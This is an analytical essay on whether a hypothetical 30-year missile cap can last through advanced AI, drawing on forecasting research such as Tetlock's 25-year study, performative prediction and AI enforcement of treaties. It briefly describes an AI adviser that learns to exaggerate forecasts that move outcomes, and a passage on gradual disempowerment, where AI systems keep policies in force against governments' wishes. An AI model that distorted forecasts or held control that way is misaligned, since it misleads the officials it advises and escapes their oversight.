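The argument depends on two strong conditions. Developers must first solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend. The institution must also start with military and economic power nobody can challenge. Even then, the claim is only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will build it. Finnveden and colleagues think the steps on preserving information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure that staff would stay faithful, because they cannot rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift.

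### A treaty that machines enforce

Neither missile state has unchallenged power, so the full argument does not cover them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes a version for two countries. They would build an AI system whose goal is to enforce their treaty, and design every military and police AI on both sides to obey it. Each country would have to verify that the other had done so, which requires the ability to read a system's goals from its internal workings. MacAskill says only that future advances could make this possible in principle.

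Such enforcement would remove several of the dangers to the missile cap described earlier. A new government could not secretly build a 501st missile if the machines in its factories would not make it. A rising state could bind itself to keep its promises, so its declining rival would have less reason to attack early.

Perfect enforcement between the two states would not stop a third state. Nor would it improve the 40 percent chance calculated earlier for a cap facing that danger, because that calculation already assumed that neither of the two would cheat. MacAskill writes that a balance among several powers could also last if defence became much easier than attack, though he adds that such periods have always been temporary so far.

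He also argues that a short period of stability can lead to a much longer one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. If it has a 10 percent chance of failing in the first period and halves that chance in each later one, its chance of never failing is about 81 percent. If the chance stayed at 10 percent in every period, the government would eventually fall. The argument therefore holds only if each period makes the next one safer, and some of the arrangements described earlier, such as Genoa's, made later periods less safe.

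The economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea that what lasts for ever must stay the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software does not age either, but stops working well as everything around it changes. Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world, and if none does, competition would continue. The resets and supervision that Finnveden and colleagues propose are a partial answer to his point about software. But their argument assumes that one institution or alliance dominates, so they have no comparable answer for a world of many competing powers.

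This kind of permanence also requires governments that want it. Holden Karnofsky notes in *Weak point in "Most important century": Lock-in* (2021) that most governments today hope to improve things rather than keep them as they are. He thinks that could change if technology gave them more control and left less to improve. MacAskill argued in a 2026 interview with Wiblin that making today's best guesses permanent risks locking in mistakes that nobody can yet see.

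An arrangement might also survive while people lose control of it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which people still vote and pass budgets but AI systems make the decisions that matter. The paper is speculative, but it raises a question about the ministers' definition of success. Under the conditions written earlier, a cap would count as having lasted even if AI systems kept it in force after both governments had stopped wanting it.

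### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress happens within a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that compressed decade, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

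The estimate rests on a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of technology = c × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and c is a constant. The power of 0.75 means doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 68 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The negative power means new ideas get harder to find. To make progress ten times faster straight away, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold. To keep up that pace for ten years, it then has to grow by 40 percent a year, which multiplies it by another factor of 29. The total increase is about 620-fold. In the cautious scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

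This leaves a wide margin, but research also needs laboratories, materials and experiments that take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments and that some fields need few of them. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They also consider a formula, based on a point by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. Under that formula, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

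Advanced AI could make arrangements much less likely to last. An arrangement with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years. If those ten years bring as much of every kind of trouble as a century normally would, its chance of lasting through them falls to 0.98 to the power of 100, or 13 percent.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because not every danger would speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people would still think and learn at the same speed, and that many institutions would keep to their timetables. An election every four years is still every four years, and the population changes that strained Lebanon's power-sharing pact depended on births and migration. Only the part of the hazard that comes from technical change would grow in step with it. If that part is half of the 2 percent, the chance of lasting the fast decade is

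0.99^10 × 0.99^100 = 0.33.

If a quarter of the risk is technical, the chance is 52 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the technical share, and there seems to be no good estimate of that. Among the six failures in the previous section's last table, technical change played a clear part only in the two missile treaties. Those are also the two most like the cap, so half seems a reasonable guess for the cap.

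Speed can also cause failures that slow change would not. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, the declining state went to war over a sudden loss of strength but not over the same loss spread across five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes this kind of war among the dangers of rapid progress, along with a first strike by a state that a rival's missile defence is about to leave exposed. Inspections could also fall behind. If automated factories could build a hundred extra missiles in two months, inspectors who take six months to notice them would be too late.

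Finnveden and colleagues also expect power to shift faster after AGI, and think this gives leaders a reason to invest in stability. So machine enforcement could protect the cap through a decade of rapid change only if both states had it working before the decade began.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

The adviser could also affect the cap by talking about it. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if making it changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of people who know how a bank predicts credit risk and change their finances to suit the model, which then stops working. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. A self-defeating prophecy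 leads people to prevent what it predicts.

The adviser's forecast could itself affect whether the cap lasts. If the adviser announced that the cap would probably collapse, both states might start preparing to race, and those preparations could end it. An announcement that the cap was safe might lead both states to cut the inspectors who kept it safe.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in general because people react to forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. If small changes in a forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, at least one forecast will come true after everyone has reacted to it.

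A formula in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows how to find it. The formula describes cases in which a confident forecast makes the result less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because the polls say she will win. If *p* is the chance without any forecast and *f* is the published forecast, the chance becomes

w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × p, where w = 4 × (f − 0.5)².

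Suppose the cap would have a 90 percent chance of lasting if nobody published a forecast. If the adviser publishes a forecast of 90 percent, the governments relax and the real chance falls to 64 percent. If it publishes 78 percent, they relax less and the real chance is 78 percent, so only the lower forecast is accurate.

Self-fulfilling forecasts cause a different problem, because they can reward exaggeration. The same paper models this by letting the real chance move part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the chance starts at 70 percent and moves halfway. An honest adviser says 70 percent and can expect a Brier score of 0.21. An adviser that says 100 percent raises the real chance to 85 percent and can expect 0.15, which is better. The Brier score favours honesty only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. Developers who train an adviser on forecasts that governments act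 on could therefore teach it to exaggerate.

Sometimes no single forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50 percent, the government orders social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise the government does nothing and many cases follow. The government's response changes abruptly at 50 percent, so the 1954 argument doesn't apply. But two conditional forecasts can both be right if one predicts many cases without distancing and the other predicts few cases with it.

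The ministers can also ask for a conditional forecast, such as an 80 percent chance if both states pay for inspections throughout and 30 percent if either stops. This works only if the forecast can't affect the outcome except by changing whether the states pay. Because both governments will read the forecast, the adviser has to state what each of them does, since a low figure might frighten one state into stopping even while the other keeps paying. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide system of long-range forecasts, also recommends conditional wording, along with several scenarios shown side by side, so that people do not give up on a future they think is fixed.

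Accuracy alone is a poor test of such advice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions of events it influences, but these predictions are not always desirable. An adviser could give an arrangement a 5 percent chance of lasting, frighten both states into leaving, and still be perfectly calibrated, even though the states would have been better off without its advice.

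### When every adviser makes the same mistake

Each missile state might protect itself by asking several AI systems. Shulman expects agreement between models from rival camps to persuade onlookers. How much it should persuade them depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. Finnveden and colleagues recommend having many AI systems vote on important decisions, much as some armed forces require two people to launch a nuclear weapon, but note that voting removes only uncorrelated errors.

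Suppose each of five advisers has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about the cap. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if half of each adviser's errors come from a mistake they all learned from the same histories, the majority is wrong at least 5 percent of the time, and adding a hundred more advisers trained on those histories would not bring that below 5 percent.

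The risk that many arrangements fail together grows when many governments rely on similar models. Imagine that 20 pairs of rival states each sign a treaty with a 30 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than half of the treaties fail is about 2 percent. Now suppose that every treaty rests on the same assumption, such as that a certain kind of submarine will stay hard to find, and that this assumption has a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Each treaty has a 90 percent chance of failing if the assumption is wrong and a 10 percent chance if it is right. Any one treaty still has a 30 percent chance of failing, but the chance that more than half fail is now 25 percent.

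Other governments' treaties are therefore weak evidence that the ministers' own treaty will last if the same adviser recommended them all. Twenty treaties that still work after ten years may show only that one shared assumption has held so far. If that assumption proved wrong, the governments would all find out at the same time, and each would have less time to react because its neighbours were reacting too.

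### What would settle it, and a new range for the cap

The case that AI enforcement can make agreements last would be stronger if two rival states let each other inspect the AI systems that control something minor, such as border sensors, and the agreement survived both a change of government and a replacement of the models. The case would be weaker if such systems began to interpret their rules differently after each update, as Hanson's argument predicts.

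The time a third state takes to copy a new weapon would be a good sign of whether AI is speeding up weapons development. The missiles banned by the INF Treaty took decades to spread. If the next comparable weapon reaches six more states in three years, the failure rates of past arrangements will understate the risk. If AI systems do most weapons research and new weapons still take 15 years to enter service, laboratories and factories are probably holding progress back. To judge the effect of forecasts, the ministers could check whether inspection budgets change soon after an adviser publishes a new forecast.

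Until such evidence arrives, they can work out the cap's chances for several possible futures. The table starts from the earlier mix of yearly risks from 1 to 4 percent, which gave an average chance of about 44 percent. It assumes that half of the risk is technical and that a fast decade, if there is one, runs from year 11 to year 20. It also assumes that machine enforcement leaves a risk of 0.5 percent a year, all from new weapons in third states.

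| What AI does during the treaty | Chance that the cap lasts 30 years |
|---|---|
| No fast decade and no machine enforcement | 44% |
| A fast decade, never any enforcement | 16% |
| A fast decade, with enforcement only afterwards | 19% |
| Enforcement from year 11, in time for the fast decade | 43% |
| Enforcement from year 11 and no fast decade | 68% |

The last row is the least plausible, since AI good enough to enforce a treaty would probably also be good enough to speed up research. If the ministers give the first row a weight of one half and split the other half equally among the other rows, the average is about 40 percent, slightly lower than before. The range changes much more than the average. Before, it was 29 to 74 percent, depending on the yearly risk. Now it is 5 percent, with the highest risk and an unprotected fast decade, to 82 percent, with the lowest risk and early enforcement.

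The adviser's 70 percent is now above every row of the table. To defend it, the adviser would have to argue that this cap starts with an unusually low risk, or that the two states will have machine enforcement operational well before year 11.

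## How accurate forecasts over ten years or more have been

The adviser could answer that it knows many details about this treaty that an average of past cases leaves out. That would be a good reason to give a probability above the base rate if such knowledge improves forecasts of outcomes 30 years away, but few researchers have measured whether it does.

### Why most old forecasts teach so little

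In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, reviewed the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. Most of the arguments he had seen for or against such forecasting relied on anecdotes about predictions that came true or famous blunders. He found a few studies that scored large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

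Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Precise forecasts can be hard to score too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Muehlhauser's researchers found two conflicting sources for the true figure, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

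Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, and without them nobody can tell whether a forecaster was well calibrated or overconfident. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions come true. She was perfectly calibrated if she gave each one a 50 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.25, but badly overconfident if she gave each one 90 percent, for a score of 0.41.

A good score means little if the questions were easy. Anyone could have predicted that the world's population would stay above five billion. A fair test therefore compares the forecaster with a simple method, such as extending the past trend. Muehlhauser seldom found such a comparison. He also doubted that the forecasters had tried very hard to be accurate, because as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known forecasting exercises had ever checked the results.

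He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. In 2015 Tetlock and Dan Gardner had written that nobody could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But Tetlock had also collected some 25-year forecasts, and the last of them did not come due until 2022.

### A 25-year test

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results of forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked them how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted if it officially announced that it had nuclear weapons and had carried out at least one verifiable test. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession,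 war or negotiation. The questions left out countries for which the answer was obvious, such as Iceland.

In 1988, four people counted as proliferation experts because they said that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, people rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 and were told to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written on the topic. That made 11 proliferation experts and 9 border experts. The rest were highly educated generalists.

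India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the lists in both years, so these three countries account for five of the 42 country questions, a base rate of 12 percent over 25 years. Borders changed in nine of 40 cases, or 23 percent. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The fourth column gives the score of someone who always forecast the base rate.

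| Topic | Years ahead | Base rate | Always stating the base rate | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

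Over all three horizons, proliferation experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experts and non-experts both beat the base rate at 25 years, which is impressive because the base rates in the table come from what happened afterwards, so no one in 1997 could have known them.

Experts forecast nuclear proliferation more accurately than non-experts, and they did so without predicting it everywhere. When experts put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 percent, they were wrong in 15 of 66 cases, while non-experts were wrong in 37 of 83. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, lists the average 25-year forecasts by country. Experts gave Pakistan a 71 percent chance of becoming a nuclear power, and non-experts gave it 51 percent. For Saudi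 Arabia, which did not build a bomb, the figures were 6 and 14 percent. Both groups gave Iran about an even chance.

### How fast accuracy falls

Brier scores worsened by about 0.005 for each extra year on border questions and 0.002 on proliferation. Part of that decline would have happened even if the forecasters had lost no skill, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and events with a probability closer to 50 percent are harder to score well on. A forecaster who always gave the base rate for border changes would score 0.09 at five years and 0.17 at 25.

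A fairer measure is how much of the base-rate forecaster's error people removed. Proliferation experts removed about two-thirds of it at 10 years and half at 25. On border questions, everyone removed over a third at 10 years but only about an eighth at 25. These shares are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

The follow-up paper uses another measure, which ignores how common the events are. It is how often a forecast for a case in which the event happened was higher than a forecast for a case in which it did not. Guessing would give 50 percent. Proliferation experts scored 98 percent at 5 years and 97 percent at 25, while non-experts fell from 93 to 89. On borders, the figure fell from 86 to 75 for everyone. Forecasters could still rank borders by risk fairly well 25 years ahead, but they had much more trouble turning that ranking into accurate probabilities.

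To look beyond 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores:

Brier score after t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)).

The constants α and β set how quickly and in what pattern the error grows. On this curve, border forecasts stop doing better than a constant forecast of 50 percent soon after year 50, while proliferation experts still do better after a century. A constant 50 percent is an easy standard to beat, since always stating the border base rate would have scored 0.17 at 25 years, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. The curve also rests on only three horizons, so the ministers should not use it to judge forecasts for 2097.

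The study has other limits, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The groups were small and rated their own expertise. Participants judged about one country a minute on a scale that rose in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of working. The experts' success also depends on three countries, and several of the nine border changes involved the same states, such as Ethiopia and Russia. So the study is good evidence that some 25-year political forecasts can beat a base rate, but it doesn't show for what share of questions this is true.

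### Judging risks that build up over time

The study also recorded how people's forecasts changed as the period grew from 5 to 25 years. If a risk stays constant, the compounding formula given earlier turns a 20 percent chance of an event within five years into 36 percent within ten and 67 percent within 25. People raised their forecasts by about 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another 8 between 10 and 25. On average, their 10- and 25-year answers differed from the formula's results by 8 percentage points.

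Most people whose first estimate was 10 percent or more then raised it too little. Proliferation experts came closest to the formula. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters stay too close to their first number. The formula could mislead in periods when the risk of border changes rises or falls, but Tetlock and colleagues say 1997 to 2022 was not such a period.

The ministers can quickly check the adviser's 30-year forecast against its forecasts for shorter periods. If the risk of failure is the same every year, a 70 percent chance of lasting 30 years implies a 94 percent chance of lasting five and an 89 percent chance of lasting ten. If the adviser gives the cap only a 90 percent chance of lasting five years, the same assumption implies a 53 percent chance of lasting 30. The adviser could still be right to say 70 percent, but it would have to explain why the treaty's yearly risk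 of failure should fall over time.

### Economic averages

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six simple statistical models on ten measures, including growth, inflation and interest rates. It used 136 national series, most covering about 150 years. For each year from about 1918 onwards, the models used only earlier data to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Each forecast was a range meant to contain the true average 68 percent of the time.

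Some measures, such as growth in income per person, tend to return to a normal level. One of the best models for these was the equation from the discussion of warning signs, in which a fraction *a* of this year's distance from normal carries over to the next. In the typical series, its forecast ranges contained the outcome 70 percent of the time at 10 years, 66 percent at 25 and 54 percent at 50. For measures that drift, such as interest rates, the best model assumed that the future would centre on today's level. Its ranges contained the outcome 70 percent of the time at 10 years and 72 percent at 25, although results at 25 years varied widely between series.

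The ranges worked partly because they were wide. For the drifting measures at 25 years, they were typically more than six times as wide as the simplest model's ranges, which contained the outcome only 9 percent of the time. The 150 years of data also provide less evidence than they might seem to, because a single country's series contains at most four separate 25-year periods and two separate 50-year ones, and a world war affects many countries' series at once. Lunsford and West judged that no model was well calibrated at 50 years. The later version, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* (Lunsford and West 2026), again finds that models of these kinds work reasonably well at 10 and 25 years.

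These results also explain why long forecasts move towards the average. After *h* years, a fraction *a*^h of the initial distance from normal remains. The next table shows this fraction for the typical values of *a* in the 2024 draft.

| Measure | Typical *a* | Distance left after 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person | 0.24 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Inflation | 0.62 | under 1% | under 1% |
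| Population growth | 0.81 | 12% | under 1% |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.90 | 35% | 7% |
| Investment as a share of output | 0.96 | 66% | 36% |

Knowing that growth is unusually fast this year barely helps an economist predict growth in 25 years, so the forecast should be the long-run average. Knowing that a country invests an unusually large share of its income is still useful over that period. If each state's willingness to honour the missile cap behaved like inflation, today's good relations would not help predict whether the states will still honour it in 2037.

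### Population, climate and technology

Population forecasts have one of the better records. In a 2000 report, the US National Academies checked projections by the United Nations and the World Bank, some from the 1950s, and found that one 40-year projection of the world's population was off by only 4 percent. Demographers have an advantage because everyone who will be over 30 at the start of 2057 will have been born by the start of 2027, though they still have to guess how many children people will have.

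One accurate projection is weak evidence, and Our World in Data, a research website, notes that population projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10 percent. It also warns that world totals can hide errors in the figures for individual countries, which are the figures the missile states would care about. If a forecaster expects 20 million too many people in one country and 20 million too few in another, the errors cancel out in the world total.

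A small percentage error in a predicted total can mean a larger percentage error in the predicted change. One of the forecasts Muehlhauser lists, from 1980, predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 percent too high but overstated the growth by more than a tenth.

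Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, four were too high and three were too low. A projection counted as consistent if measurement error and natural variation could account for the difference between it and the observed warming, so one covering a short or noisy period could pass fairly easily.

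A climate projection depends on how the planet responds to greenhouse gases and on how much of those gases people will emit. Physics can help only with the response. To test that separately, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate:

warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

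Suppose a model projected that forcing would rise by 2 units and temperature by 1 degree, but forcing rose by 1 unit and temperature by half a degree. The projection was wrong by half a degree, yet the formula gives 1.85 degrees for both the model and the real climate. The error came from the emissions assumed in the projection, since the model was right about how temperature responds to forcing. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

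The test also showed that some forecasts were accurate by luck. Several models from the 1970s overestimated how strongly the air would respond to forcing because they did not include the delay caused by the oceans. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the expected forcing too small and roughly cancelled out the first error. The ministers should therefore examine the adviser's reasons even if its early forecasts come true.

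Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, found that standard statistical methods predicted global temperature 10 and 20 years ahead at least as well as a complex model from Britain's Hadley Centre. They recommended combining the two. But a trend fitted to past temperatures cannot predict what would happen if governments cut emissions sharply, which is another example of Lucas's point about new policies.

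Technology forecasts have no comparably useful score. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to one of the larger studies, but it reached some odd verdicts because it treated every old forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year. He advised against drawing major conclusions from it. Individual forecasts do show how large the errors can be. In 1967 someone predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community, evidently meaning nuclear power, would grow a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, to 370,000 megawatts. In 2000, the six countries that were members in 1967 had about a quarter of that. Muehlhauser warned about anecdotes like this one, which can't establish how often such forecasts fail.

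### Why some subjects are easier

Inertia makes long-range forecasting easier, because a population or a stock of missiles changes only through additions and removals. Knowing the mechanism also helps. Physicists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and any country that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium. Forecasters can use long records to estimate how wrong they are likely to be.

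Tetlock and colleagues report that the political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the 25-year study, called the second of these conditions "causal regularity". He argued that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. The paths to a bomb fit that description, whereas borders change for many local reasons that few people could know in every country. Poast (2023) gives a similar explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*: proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss important facts.

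Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suspected that non-experts had relied too much on a general theory that threatened states will seek nuclear weapons. Her suggestion fits the averages, since experts gave lower figures than non-experts for most of the threatened states that could have built a bomb but did not, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Because so few countries did build one, all these explanations were easy to come up with after the event, and testing them would require a new set of forecasts.

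### The sceptics' case

Sceptics make a strong general argument that small accidents can send history in a different direction, that nobody can measure all of them, and that nobody knows in advance whether a society will return to its old course. On this view, luck alone would produce a few good long-range forecasts if enough people made them. The more moderate view, which Tetlock and his co-authors call meliorism, is that only some systems correct small disturbances and stay predictable for decades.

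The proliferation result is hard to dismiss as luck alone. Tetlock and colleagues found that the experts' advantage remained when they counted as hard only the three countries that tested weapons, and also when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This weakens the objection that the experts won by ruling out easy cases such as Sweden. The choice of questions is a stronger objection, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they picked subjects on which forecasters had a chance.

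Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and moderates settle such arguments by betting, before a study, on how large the experts' advantage will be. In their illustration, sceptics expect an advantage of 0, give or take 0.1, and moderates expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. Each number is the experts' average advantage divided by how much that advantage varies from question to question. The actual results were 0.40 for proliferation and about −0.08 for borders, where experts did slightly worse.

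Allowing for sampling error of about 0.09, the proliferation result is about 30 times as likely if the moderates are right as if the sceptics are, and the border result is about four times as likely if the sceptics are right. Together, the results favour the moderates by about eight to one. That ratio overstates the evidence, because forecasts for the same country at three horizons are not independent, and nobody made these predictions before the results were known.

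The sceptics' best evidence may be that a single event can decide how accurate forecasters look. In 1997 proliferation experts gave nuclear war an average 5 percent chance within ten years, and non-experts gave it 13 percent. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. Had war broken out by 2007, the experts' combined Brier score on the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Nobody knows whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. The cap raises the same difficulty, because an adviser that calls a sudden breakdown very unlikely can look accurate for 29 years.

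Sceptics are probably right to doubt forecasts of things such as who will lead a country in 25 years. But doubting forecasts on every subject would mean ignoring knowledge that proved useful for forecasting 25 years ahead. It would also leave the ministers with only base rates, which are themselves forecasts that the future will resemble the past.

### How far to pull a forecast towards the base rate

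The middle course is to keep some of the adviser's difference from the base rate and discard the rest:

adjusted forecast = base rate + k × (adviser's forecast − base rate).

If *k* is 1, the ministers accept the adviser's figure, and if *k* is 0 they ignore it. The best value for a group of past forecasts is

k = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / v.

Here *p* is how often the event happened, m₁ is the average forecast when it did, m₀ is the average when it did not, and *v* is the variance of the forecasts. For border experts at 25 years, *p* was 0.225, m₁ was 0.37, m₀ was 0.14 and *v* works out at about 0.056, so *k* is about 0.7. The same calculation gives these values for the other groups.

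| Forecasts | Best *k* at 10 years | Best *k* at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, experts | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| New nuclear powers, non-experts | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Border changes, experts | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Border changes, non-experts | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The 10-year forecasts needed almost no correction, but the 25-year forecasts would have been more accurate with about three-tenths of their difference from the base rate removed. If *k*, the share of that difference worth keeping, continues to fall at the same pace, it reaches about 0.6 at 30 years, or about 0.75 for experts on a technical subject such as proliferation. These figures are rough because they use base rates known only in hindsight and because chance has a large effect on them, as shown by the scatter between 0.6 and 1.3 when the same method is applied at 5 years.

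These results also come from individuals making hurried judgements. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, probably because it cancelled out random errors. A figure that already averages independent forecasts therefore needs less correction. If an adviser started from the ministers' own base rate and allowed for its past errors, its figure may need no correction, because correcting it again would count the same uncertainty twice.

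For the missile cap, the ministers' estimate was about 40 percent and the adviser's was 70. With *k* at 0.6, the adjusted forecast is 58 percent. That assumes the adviser forecasts as well as the people in Tetlock's study, which it has not yet shown. Until it does, halving *k* to 0.3 is a reasonable judgement and gives a forecast of 49 percent.

### Which questions about the cap are more predictable

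The ministers can improve the forecast by splitting it into parts, because no single *k* suits every part. The 30-year values below are judgements based on the closest record.

| Question | Closest record | Suggested *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Will a particular third state build this missile? | New nuclear powers | 0.75 for a proven expert |
| Will either government leave the treaty? | Border changes | 0.6 |
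| Could each state afford an arms race in 2050? | Economic averages | Use a wide range from a simple model |
| How many people over 30 will each state have in 2057? | Population | Close to 1 |
| Will a new weapon make the limit meaningless? | Technology, with no usable score | 0.3 or less |

The question about a third state is the most promising, because it matters a great deal and there are signs to look for. A new missile needs engines, guidance and flight tests, most of which take years and are hard to hide. Suppose the base rate gives a 40 percent chance that some third state will build the missile by 2057, while a proven expert who has studied the likely candidates says 10 percent. With *k* at 0.75, the ministers should use about 18 percent.

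Whether a government will withdraw depends on elections, crises and personalities, so forecasting it is more like forecasting a border dispute than forecasting population. In Tetlock's study, people underestimated the 25-year chance of border change by about 3 percentage points on average. Population is easy to forecast but less helpful than it looks, because a 20-year-old recruit in 2057 will not be born until about 2037.

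## Testing an AI system's long-range forecasts

The adjusted forecast of 49 percent includes a guess about how far to trust an adviser with no long-range record. The ministers would rather replace that guess with a test. AI systems have a forecasting record, and the best do very well, but nearly all their forecasts have been on questions that resolved within months.

### How well AI systems forecast now

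ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters used to lead, but by July 2026 several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, built by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on them, and combines forecasts from several language models.

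Parity means only that the institute, which runs the benchmark, could not tell the scores apart. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent. These results are consistent with either equal skill or a small human lead. The institute also has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions, because it last collected their predictions in 2024. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

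Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports further objections from some superforecasters. They say that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. They also say that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. But the institute partly agrees about the data, and it considers questions from prediction markets more important, which often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters on those questions as well.

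A system can do fairly well on market questions by copying the market, because the price of a bet is in effect the crowd's probability. *The copier line* explains that ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A system that repeated the price would therefore exactly match the market. The superforecasters beat the price by about 0.017 on average, but over only 57 questions. Those 57 count as much in their overall score as 521 questions from databases, so each carries about nine times the weight of a database question. The adviser on the missile cap would have no market price for 2057 to copy.

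Results from live tournaments agree with the benchmark. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In February, Metaculus (2026) had said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The Cup does not prove that AI has already done so. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Even so, it is now hard to deny that AI systems forecast near-term events about as well as very good human forecasters.

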